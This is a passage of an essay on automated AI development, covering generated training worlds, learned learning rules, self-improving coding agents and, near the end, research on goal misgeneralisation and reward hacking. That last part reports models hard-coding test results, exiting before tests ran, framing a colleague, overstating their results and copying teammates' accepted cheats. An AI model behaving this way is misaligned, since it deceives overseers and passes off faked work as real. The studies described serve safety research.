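Much office work falls between these cases, because a program can check whether an agent booked the right flight or updated the right record. In the AllSpark Team's *CompoWorld* (2026), coding agents built 448 simulated services with 10,130 tools. A random walk then linked services into tasks that require carrying information from one service to the next. There are about 89 million ordered ways to pick three different services, though many wouldn't make a sensible task. After training on about 3,000 worked examples and 1,000 RL tasks, an open model scored 9.17 points higher on average across eight benchmarks, though some of the gain may come from the worked examples rather than the RL.

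A language model can also simulate the software itself by predicting what a real program would return after each command. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used such a model to make 4,000 practice environments in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, from a small set of real sessions. This turns limited real experience into much more training material, but the agent will also learn from any incorrect response the simulator gives. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off between programmed environments, which give known, controllable feedback, and models that learn from real-world video, which offer more breadth and realism.

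Google DeepMind's Genie models belong to the second kind. Genie 3 generates a world from a text prompt, producing 24 frames a second as a person or an agent moves through it. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) call such models a stepping stone to general AI because they could supply "an unlimited curriculum" of environments. They placed an existing agent, SIMA, in several of these worlds and gave it goals to reach. This tested whether the two systems worked together, but not whether SIMA learned anything lasting.

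Genie 3 kept its worlds consistent for only a few minutes, allowed a limited range of actions and modelled interactions between several agents poorly. A DeepMind researcher told Engadget that nobody would use Genie 3 as an agent's only training environment (*Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*). Its successor, announced in October in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), adds sound, more advanced physics and steering by Google's Gemini models.

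A simulated world doesn't come with a reward. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its SIMA 2 agent first learned from human demonstrations, then improved at unfamiliar games through its own play, including in new Genie worlds. Gemini supplied the feedback. A world generator like Genie can therefore provide endless places to practise, but training still depends on feedback from a model that makes mistakes.

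### Which skills leave the generator

The evidence for transfer is strongest in mathematics and software. The *Absolute Zero* and *CompoWorld* models improved on tests that their generators hadn't produced, although both models had already been pretrained. Software also favours transfer because a simulated calendar can behave almost exactly like a real one. PAIRED's agents coped with human-drawn mazes, but those mazes used the same kinds of walls and goals as the training mazes.

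There is much less evidence for physical skills. SIMA 2 transferred from some virtual worlds to others. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, is open-minded about using SIMA 2 in robotics but says the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

Generating more training worlds won't correct an error that they all share. Genie 3's visual memory extends back only about a minute. An agent trained in its worlds for long enough might learn that the contents of a cupboard can change whenever it looks away for longer than a minute, and training in more kitchens from the same model would reinforce that belief. Correcting it would take some experience of a real kitchen, or of a simulator that someone had checked against one.

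## What happens when the methods are combined?

Clune's plan requires good generated tasks, a good learning rule and a good architecture, and the searches for them have to work together. The combined searches also have to achieve more than any one of them would alone with the same total computing power.

Researchers have tried few direct combinations. Those covered here are small, and none shows how much combining the methods contributed. The approach that has gone furthest replaces nested searches with a language model that rewrites code. It produces better systems, and some of the gains carry over to new problems. There is much less evidence that an improved system is better at improving its successor.

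### The cost of nested searches

*GREMLIN* estimates that discovering Disco57, an early DiscoRL rule, took 34.2 billion steps, based on about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games. People had designed the agents' networks in advance. An architecture search that repeated the discovery for each of 100 network designs would need 3.42 trillion steps.

The search for the later rule, Disco103, took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, so running a separate search for each of 100 network designs would keep the same hardware busy for 250 days. A large company could afford that, but 100 designs is a tiny architecture search. The evolutionary search that found AmoebaNet trained 20,000 networks, and repeating the rule discovery for each would take about 137 years on the same hardware.

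One run per design wouldn't be reliable either. *GREMLIN* used its learned rule to train five agents on Space Invaders, changing only the random seed. Three scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34. A search that tried each design once could easily discard a good one after an unlucky run. Three runs per design would raise the total for 100 designs to more than 10 trillion steps.

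### Shortcuts and what they miss

The simplest way to use fewer steps is to discover the rule once and reuse it. Disco103's weights stay fixed while it trains new agents, which can have different architectures. Suppose a search tests 100 networks this way, training each on ten games for 200 million steps per game. That adds 200 billion steps to the original 34.2 billion, and the sum is about 7% of the nested total.

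But a network may look bad only because the old rule doesn't suit it. Suppose an agent's score depends on its network and its rule as follows.

| | Old learning rule | New learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Old network** | 10 | 8 |
| **New network** | 7 | 14 |

A search that changes one part at a time starts at a score of 10, gets 7 with the new network and 8 with the new rule, and stops without trying both together, which would score 14. Alternating between the two searches doesn't help, because either change alone makes the agent worse.

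Another shortcut is to judge candidates by a proxy that takes less compute, such as a short training run. *GREMLIN* used agent lifetimes of 100,000 to 1 million steps, while DiscoRL used 20 million to 200 million. But a search that stopped each test at 500,000 steps would have rejected *GREMLIN*'s rule as useless on Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a target height. The agents averaged −499 at that point, which is almost complete failure, yet by 4 million steps four of the five had learned to reach the goal.

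Candidate networks can also share weights during training, as in DARTS, but rankings based on shared weights are often wrong even when the learning rule is fixed. If the search also learned the rule, the rule would adapt to the mixture of networks and might not suit the network the search finally picked.

The last option is a joint search, in which each candidate is a complete pair of network and rule. This removes the nesting, since the search tests each pair once instead of looking for the best rule for every network. It could find the 14 in the table. However, the number of possible pairs is the number of networks multiplied by the number of rules, and the search may discard a good network paired with a poor rule before trying it with a better one.

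### Meta-RL as a network designer

*Learning to reinforcement learn for Neural Architecture Search* (Gomez Robles and Vanschoren, 2019) combines all three methods in one system. Its meta-RL agent designs the networks, which are ordinary image classifiers, so the arrangement differs from the one Clune had in mind. The system still tests whether learning to learn can reduce the computation that architecture search needs.

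Each image dataset is an environment in which the agent builds a neural network. At each step the agent adds a layer, choosing among three sizes of convolution and four kinds of pooling, or declares the network finished. A program trains the network for 12 passes through the data, and the network's accuracy is the agent's reward. The agent has a recurrent memory and receives its previous action and reward, as in RL². It trained on datasets of handwritten characters, then flowers, then textures.

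On the handwritten characters, the meta-RL agent did worse than an ordinary DQN agent. On flowers and textures it did better from the first steps, and the DQN agent caught up only after many more episodes. This head start may not come from meta-learning, because the meta-RL agent kept its weights between datasets while the DQN agent started from scratch on each one. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary agent that kept its weights, which might have had the same head start.

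Gomez Robles and Vanschoren then froze the agent's weights and had it design networks for two new image datasets, one of aircraft and one of birds. It built fairly good networks immediately, but the networks didn't improve over 2,000 steps, and the agent's choices didn't differ significantly between the two datasets. It seems to have learned a general way of designing networks that works for many kinds of image, rather than how to adapt to a new kind.

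After longer training, its best networks classified 50.1% of aircraft and 24.2% of birds correctly, compared with 30.9% and 6.7% for a cut-down version of VGG-19, a human-designed network. That version was a weak baseline because it kept only two of VGG-19's blocks. The best network in the short training runs was also not the best after full training, a common problem when short runs are used as a proxy for full training.

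In a larger search space that allowed branching networks, the agent converged on simple chains, and only about one network in ten had branches. All the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, with 26 days of training for the meta-RL agent and 18 for DQN. The results suggest that the methods are hard to combine with so little computing power, but they don't establish whether the idea is sound.

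### Evolving the whole learning program

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, is a pure example of joint search. Each candidate is a short program with one part that sets up the memory, one that makes a prediction and one that learns from the error. The prediction part is in effect the architecture, and the learning part is the update rule. Evolution can change either at any time. It starts with empty programs and builds them from basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices.

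Starting from nothing, the search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. On simple image tasks, it also found other techniques that researchers use, including adding noise to the inputs, normalising the gradient and averaging the weights over time. When training data was scarce, it found a technique similar to dropout, a standard way to stop a network from memorising. The best programs beat simple human-designed networks of similar size.

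That result matters for Clune's argument because it shows that one search can invent an architecture and a learning algorithm together, starting from very little human knowledge. But most of what it found had been known for decades, and the tasks were tiny. Evolution had to test an enormous number of programs to get that far, and nothing suggests that the same method would reach a transformer with a modern optimiser in a reasonable time.

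A later Google project used the same method but started its search from AdamW, a widely used human-designed optimiser, instead of from an empty program. In 2023 it produced Lion, a simpler optimiser that needs less memory. The researchers tidied up the final formula by hand. The search covered only the optimiser, and humans again chose the architecture.

### Automated RL

Automated RL has the more practical aim of automating the choices a person would otherwise make before training an RL agent. As Refaei Afshar and colleagues describe it, an outer loop makes these choices, trains the agent, and uses the result to revise any of them.

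One example is the travelling salesman problem, where an agent must find the shortest route through a set of cities. The system has to choose how to represent the map, which RL algorithm to run, and what network and learning rate to use. Two representations, four algorithms, 20 networks and ten learning rates already give 1,600 combinations. The best learning rate for one algorithm is often wrong for another, so researchers normally search for algorithms and settings together.

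Some methods save time by treating candidate algorithms as arms of a bandit and switching among them during training, so that no candidate needs a full run. These methods can only choose from a list fixed in advance, such as DQN and PPO, so they can't produce a new algorithm.

SEARL, a 2021 system by Jörg Franke and colleagues, tunes both the training settings and the network architecture while the agents are still learning. It keeps a population of agents, copies the better ones, and mutates their learning rates or adds layers and units to their networks. All the agents learn from one shared store of experience. On simulated robots, SEARL needed up to ten times less experience for tuning than an earlier population method. Combining searches can therefore make tuning much more efficient, though the gain here comes mainly from sharing data, and SEARL still relies on an RL algorithm designed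 by people.

### How to measure the gain from combining

None of these studies isolates what the combination contributes. To do that, an experiment has to fill in all four cells of a table like the one above: both old parts, each new part alone, and both new parts together. The extra gain from using them together is then

$$S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{network}} - S_{\text{rule}} + S_{\text{neither}} = 14 - 7 - 8 + 10 = 9$$

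If this number were zero, researchers could run the two searches separately and then combine the results, and a joint search would waste computation. If it were large and positive, Clune would be right that the parts need to develop together. It could also be negative, since a better architecture and a better learning rule may fix the same weakness.

The test also has to keep total computation equal, including the computation used by the searches. If a combined system uses ten times as much computation as either search alone, it should be compared with each search run alone on ten times as much computation.

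The Adaptive Agent experiments provide some of this evidence. Training on more tasks helped the larger of two networks more than the smaller one, so the benefit of more tasks depended on the network. But people had designed both networks, and the difference between them was size.

### Language models that rewrite code

Most recent work combines the methods more loosely. A language model proposes changes to a program, a test scores each changed version, and the system keeps those that score well. AI companies have already trained the model with RL, and it learns in context from the results of earlier experiments. The program it changes can be an architecture, a learning rule or the code of an AI agent. In that sense all three methods are present. This approach takes far less compute because, as with DiscoPOP, a language model needs far fewer attempts to find a sensible idea.

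AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind coding agent that also found new algorithms for poker-like games, works this way. It keeps a database of programs, shows Gemini models some of the best, and asks them for edits. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. The company also said AlphaEvolve had sped up an operation used in training Gemini, the model family it relies on, and that this shortened the training by 1%.

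AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a case of an AI system helping to build its successor, but the effect is very small. Even if every generation cut training time by another 1%, ten generations would cut it by less than 10%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by rewriting the coding agent itself, meaning the software around a fixed language model. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examines its own failures on a programming benchmark, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

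In 2025, Clune and his colleagues reported that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, improved from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. It outperformed a version in which the agent making the changes stayed fixed and a version without the archive of earlier agents. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only the current best would have dropped them. This supports Clune's old argument that a search needs stepping stones.

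*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classifies AlphaEvolve as a precursor to recursive self-improvement rather than a full example, because its rules for proposing, choosing and evaluating changes stay largely fixed. The survey adds that self-modifying agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, may also depend on a fixed procedure for producing and testing their changes.

### Flint, a product of automated research

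Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, has applied the approach to a whole language model. In October 2026 it released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Flint is a mixture of experts, meaning that only part of the network processes each token.

Recursive says its automated research system, the Eureka Machine, contributed to nearly every part of developing Flint, including the data, optimisers, training recipes and architecture. The architecture search began with a design of 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token, and varied the number and width of experts. The final design has 40 billion parameters, with 2.5 billion active. The system then looked for ways to compress the trained model and wrote specialised code to run it on Apple and Nvidia chips. According to the company, the compressed model scores within 0.7 points of the original, and Flint leads similar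 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on coding benchmarks.

Some of the outside evidence concerns speed. *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a statement by Nvidia that the specialised code made Flint 55% faster on one of Nvidia's machines. Nvidia sells the machine, so it has an interest in the result, but others can easily check the speed.

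Flint is the closest finished product to Clune's combination, and a small team built it in under four months. But it is weak evidence of how much the automation added, because people were involved throughout and Recursive has published no comparison with the same team working without the Eureka Machine. The architecture search also kept to a familiar design. Reducing the active parameters from 3 billion to 2.5 billion means reading about 17% fewer weights per token, which is useful on a laptop but doesn't give the model new abilities.

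Recursive describes Flint as the starting point for a research process that improves with each model it produces. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026) distinguishes research systems that improve themselves from short runs that optimise one small training program. Flint would belong to the first kind if it, or something learned in making it, made the next model easier to build, which Recursive hasn't yet shown.

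### Does the search really improve the system?

People who say that an AI system improves itself may mean one of three things, each of which needs its own test. They may mean that the search produced a better system, that the gains carry over to problems not used in the search, or, in the distinctively recursive sense, that the improved system is better at producing further improvements.

Weco AI's AIDE² is a good case because its developers tried to test all three. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with a simple agent that improves code for machine learning and optimisation problems. A second agent, designed by people, kept rewriting the first one's code. A rewrite replaced the current version only if it scored higher on private tests, with the same spending limit for every version. Over eight days, the system made 99 proposals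 and accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

Seven accepted improvements sounds like steady progress, but some of that would happen by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what to expect if no proposal is any better than the original and only noise separates their scores. The search accepts a proposal whenever it beats every earlier score. With $i$ equally good candidates so far, the latest has a $1/i$ chance of being the highest. Over 99 proposals and the original, the expected number of acceptances is

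$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3. The 0.075 rise in the score isn't decisive either, because noise alone could produce it. The highest of 100 equally good candidates would score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, which is 0.075 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03.

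The calculation assumes independent errors of equal size, which may not hold for real proposals, so it doesn't show that AIDE²'s result was only luck. As with ASI-Arch, though, tests not used to choose the winner are much better evidence than scores from the search.

AIDE²'s final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on four outside benchmarks. One involved improving the forecasts of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the search. The improved agents found nearly the same good solution every time, while the original and the human-designed agents found a comparable one at most once in three attempts.

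The changes also make sense. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far, while the improved one uses a bandit algorithm to divide its effort among five strategies. It also summarises its history instead of rereading all of it, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments. A good engineer might have made the same changes, so the discovery is modest, but it is valuable if finding such improvements no longer takes an engineer two years.

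### How far the gains carry over

AIDE² seems to have been tested better than many similar systems. Chen and colleagues looked at 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. By their count, 60% tested the final system on tasks that hadn't influenced any choice during the search. In a random sample that people checked carefully, the figure was 45%. The other studies may have found real gains, but readers can't tell how much of the reported score comes from fitting the test.

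When researchers tested systems on both the tasks used to improve them and new tasks, the gains were often smaller on the new ones. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 programming tasks it evolved on. On two benchmarks it hadn't used, it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. This is a fairly good result, given that an agent evolved by a competing method lost 3.4 points on one of those benchmarks.

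In another study, developers removed the restraints meant to stop a system from specialising too much, then evolved it. The version that scored highest during the search, at 92.8, averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the system's average before any evolution.

Further rounds of self-improvement may bring smaller gains. A system for reading heart recordings gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, while its score on the data it used for feedback kept improving. Scores on three of the seven outside benchmarks got worse in the last round. Progress slowed rather than accelerated, and if that pattern is typical, self-improvement would level off long before general intelligence. It may not be typical, since other systems kept improving for longer.

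These results resemble those for learned update rules and in-context learners. A search finds whatever scores well on its tests, and how well the result works on other tasks depends on how varied those tests were. AIDE² used three families of tasks, which may be why its gains carried over to other tasks.

### Does a better system make a better improver?

Changes in the size of a system's gains from one round to the next prove very little about whether the improver has become better. Gains may shrink despite a better improver because the system is already near its limit, or grow because the system has reached a point from which improvement is easy.

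The better test starts both improvers from the same system. Researchers make two copies of it, have the earlier improver work on one and the later improver on the other with equal budgets, and compare the results on fresh tests. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. In 26 of the 90 studies, researchers claim to have produced a better improver, but in only four of those did they run a swap test with matched budgets.

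Of the four, MetaRSI has the clearest positive result. Its original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points, while the updated improver raised an identical copy's score by 7.2. Neither search used the test tasks.

The results from the other three are less clear. STOP, an early system that rewrote its own code-improving program, produced a better improver when it ran on GPT-4, but not when it ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A third system, MASS, did better according to AI judges, but its scores stayed flat on two benchmarks graded by running the code. In the fourth study, a learned method for updating an agent's skills did better than the method it started from.

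AIDE² ran a swap test too. Srikanth and colleagues had the best agent from the first 50 steps do the rewriting in place of the human-designed agent. Both agents started with the same code and got three runs of 50 steps each. The runs ended at an average of 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The self-improved agent reached its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, which could be a real advantage, but three runs are too few to tell. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would cost too much.

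So getting better at research tasks didn't clearly make the agent better at improving research agents. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes stronger agents from stronger ways of improving them. The two abilities might eventually improve together, since rewriting an agent is itself an AI research task. But an improvement that mainly saves money on long prompts may help with only one of them.

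Even a clear win in one swap test would cover only one generation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which each system in a whole sequence must help build a successor that either needs less work for a similar further gain or gains more from the same resources. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly separates whether a new procedure teaches better from whether the improved improver can improve itself.

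*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the September 2026 survey, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies don't establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. That seems right. The first of the three claims has good support, and the second has support in some systems. There are a few encouraging experiments for the third, most of them over a single step.

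### Can AI systems do the research themselves?

The systems above mostly work on problems whose solutions can be scored quickly and automatically. Inventing a new method is harder, because most ideas fail and it takes judgment to tell which failed ideas are worth pursuing.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. It paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they had already been exposed to the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

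This is strong evidence against the idea that those models could replace a good research team. The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because a human method becomes known only if it works. Other researchers probably tried ideas that added 2% or nothing, and nobody used those as the standard. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same problem and budget. Still, a system meant to discover its own successors has to find the ideas that work, not just typical ones.

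Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers hadn't been published, so the agents couldn't have read them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Although two questions is a very small sample, the outcome fits with Epoch AI's finding, in that the agents could run the experiments but had more trouble interpreting them.

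AI already seems to be speeding up AI development inside the companies. The independent evaluator METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

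METR's estimate and Epoch AI's test are compatible, because an assistant that can't come up with a good new method may still save researchers a lot of time on code, experiments and analysis. Progress can also speed up without improvements becoming easier to find. If each hour of research produces half as much progress as before because the easy ideas are gone, but AI lets the company do four times as much research in a month, monthly progress still doubles. It would keep accelerating only if the amount of research kept growing faster than the problems got harder, which depends on chips and experiments as well as the quality of the models.

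## Would such a system pursue the goal it was trained on?

An outer loop keeps the learners that get the best results on the training tasks, whether they pursue the reward or something that merely coincided with it in training. Experiments have shown that agents trained by ordinary RL can learn such accidental goals even when the reward is correct. The claim that meta-learning and architecture search make this more likely is still supported mostly by argument rather than experiments.

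### When the learner is itself an optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues think most image classifiers aren't optimisers either.

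Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible network weights. If it finds a network that searches through plans, that network is a second optimiser, and its objective may differ from the base objective, which is the score used in training, such as expected return. The network's learned objective is whatever it uses to choose among its plans. Nobody writes this objective, and training keeps it only because the resulting behaviour scored well.

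Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. A network that aims for doors and a network that aims for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second network would skilfully find its way to the furniture. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that doesn't distinguish between two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one.

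Hubinger and colleagues expect systems to learn the wrong objective often, because many objectives match the reward on the training tasks and most of those differ from it elsewhere. A wrong objective can also be easier to pursue. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people care about things like food and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about passing on her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than simply disliking pain.

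Their argument also needs a reason why training would find an optimiser in the first place. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of task, each requiring a different strategy. Training has a budget of $P$ bits of search, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It costs $f(x)$ bits to find a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself on each task. Training spends the rest of the budget on tuning the network, spread over all the tasks, so each task gets

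$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, the best $x$ for 10 kinds of task is 5, and training supplies almost all of the roughly 1,000 bits per task. With 100 kinds, the best $x$ is 50, and training adds 75 bits per task. With 200 kinds, the best $x$ is 100, which uses up the whole budget, so all the task-specific search happens inside the network. Nobody knows the real $f$, and real tasks share strategies, so the model shows only that more varied tasks favour learned optimisers, not how strongly.

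### Why this route fits the argument

Meta-learning depends on varied tasks and often gives the learner a memory, which allows longer computations. Hubinger and colleagues judged that meta-RL research came closer than any other machine learning research to producing learned optimisers. They thought memory lasting across episodes would favour learned optimisers even more, though they called such a design "completely hypothetical". But RL² had already carried its memory through two episodes in the same maze, and the Adaptive Agent later did so over many more attempts.

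Architecture search may add what has been called an information funnel. Ordinary training sets every weight directly, whereas evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly. Similarly, a search for one way of designing networks for many problems can't store a separate answer to each problem, so it may favour compact, general procedures such as search. This is a hypothesis, and it applies less to methods such as DARTS, which train the chosen network's weights directly afterwards.

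An outer loop can also select for effects that the inner loop ignores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and the outer loop regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%, including their weights. For example, each learner might recommend news articles, with an inner loop that rewards it only for predicting the next click. That reward doesn't favour making readers more predictable later, but a recommender that happens to narrow its readers' tastes will predict better over time, so the outer loop will copy it.

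The risk differs between kinds of meta-learning. A learned update rule such as Disco103 is a separate program that trains agents, and Hubinger and colleagues leave that case out of their argument. A network that learns in context needn't be an optimiser. For the bandits with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal network stores one number and picks an arm by its sign, without comparing plans. The argument therefore applies to only some learned learning algorithms, and it is hard to tell which without a precise general definition of an optimiser.

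### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers can look for accidental goals without knowing whether a network contains an optimiser. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation by an agent's behaviour. In a new environment, the agent still acts competently but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal.

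Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

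In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since a coin often lies on the way. The trained agent moved right past coins without seeking them out, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent hadn't learned one consistent alternative goal either. Its training algorithm, PPO, trains a policy alongside an estimate of value. The value estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, because its policy had learned to go right. An agent guided by its own value estimates would have stayed at the wall.

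Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found similar failures in other settings. The first three cases below come from Langosco and colleagues and the last two from Shah and colleagues.

| Task | In training | In the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | The agent went to the corner |
| Reach a yellow line | The line is the only goal | A red line and a yellow gem | The agent chose the gem 89% of the time |
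| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Collect apples, using shields against monsters | 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | 200 steps, with the monsters often gone | The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Work out sums, asking for unknown values | Ten examples in the prompt, each with two unknowns | A sum with no unknowns, 6 + 2 | The language model asked "What's 6?" |

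Another of Shah and colleagues' cases is especially relevant to meta-learning. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, a partner bot often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route. It also received its past rewards as an input, so it could have worked out the order from those. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Training had taught the agent to learn each new order quickly from its partner rather than from the reward.

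That failure occurred in an existing agent, but Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to go wrong, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. Langosco and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a learned optimiser. The experiments support Hubinger and colleagues' claim that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but not their argument about optimisers.

### Which accidental goal an agent picks up

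In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second coloured shape. They tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, often with colours or shapes the agent had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they used some of its choices to score the objects, and the scores predicted its preference in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents had developed fairly consistent preferences, although training had never required them to choose between objects.

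These agents usually favoured shape over colour, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues favoured colour, preferring a yellow gem to a red line. Such preferences seem hard to guess in advance, but Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts them from an agent's training history with good accuracy. The model could become very useful if it works outside small mazes.

They also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even preferences for features the second goal lacked. Language models go through several stages of training, and an agent that learns from a stream of generated tasks goes through many more. If the result carries over, correcting the reward late in training may not remove a goal the agent acquired early.

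### Reward hacking and its spread

Sometimes the reward itself is faulty, and a system earns it without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Fixing the reward should help. But if a model that learns to cheat on one task also starts to misbehave on others, the problem is much like an accidental goal.

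There is some evidence that training a model on one kind of task can change how it behaves on others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes further training of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, for instance by skipping tests or hard-coding the expected results. The model became more deceptive in evaluations unrelated to those tasks.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used RL to train open models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, which a model could exploit by, for example, ending the program before the tests ran. Many of the models learned to cheat, including some instructed not to. In a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, a 7-billion-parameter model did so 65% of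 the time, and a second model, trained with a different random seed, did so 39% of the time. Yet when asked directly about alignment, the same two models gave bad answers only 5.5% and 7.5% of the time. A 120-billion-parameter model changed little in one set-up, and its overall misalignment fell in another. Learning to reward hack can therefore affect a model's other behaviour, but how much varies a lot with the model and the training.

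*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that cheating can also spread without any training. The agents' weights were fixed, and they worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Among agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated on their own, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

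Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% also cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. This looks more like in-context learning from a bad example than a lasting goal.

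It still matters for automated research. If a system such as AlphaEvolve kept a program that scored well only by exploiting the test, then gave it to a language model to improve, the program could have the same effect as the accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments. Something similar happened in a group of 100 agents that shared a library of results. According to tbreak, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems when one of them found an exploit, which helped the group clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for example by auditing the fake solutions or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the exploit.

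But models differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. This is good evidence that copying isn't inevitable, though it doesn't show which part of the model's training caused this behaviour. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

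### Clune's own warnings

Clune wrote in 2019 that his proposed route was more dangerous than the manual path because, by definition, it tries to start a runaway process that produces intelligence greater than ours. He said someone might combine the right ingredients with enough computing power and find out only afterwards that it had worked. He considered this unlikely any time soon and expected signs of progress first, but he didn't rule out a sudden jump.

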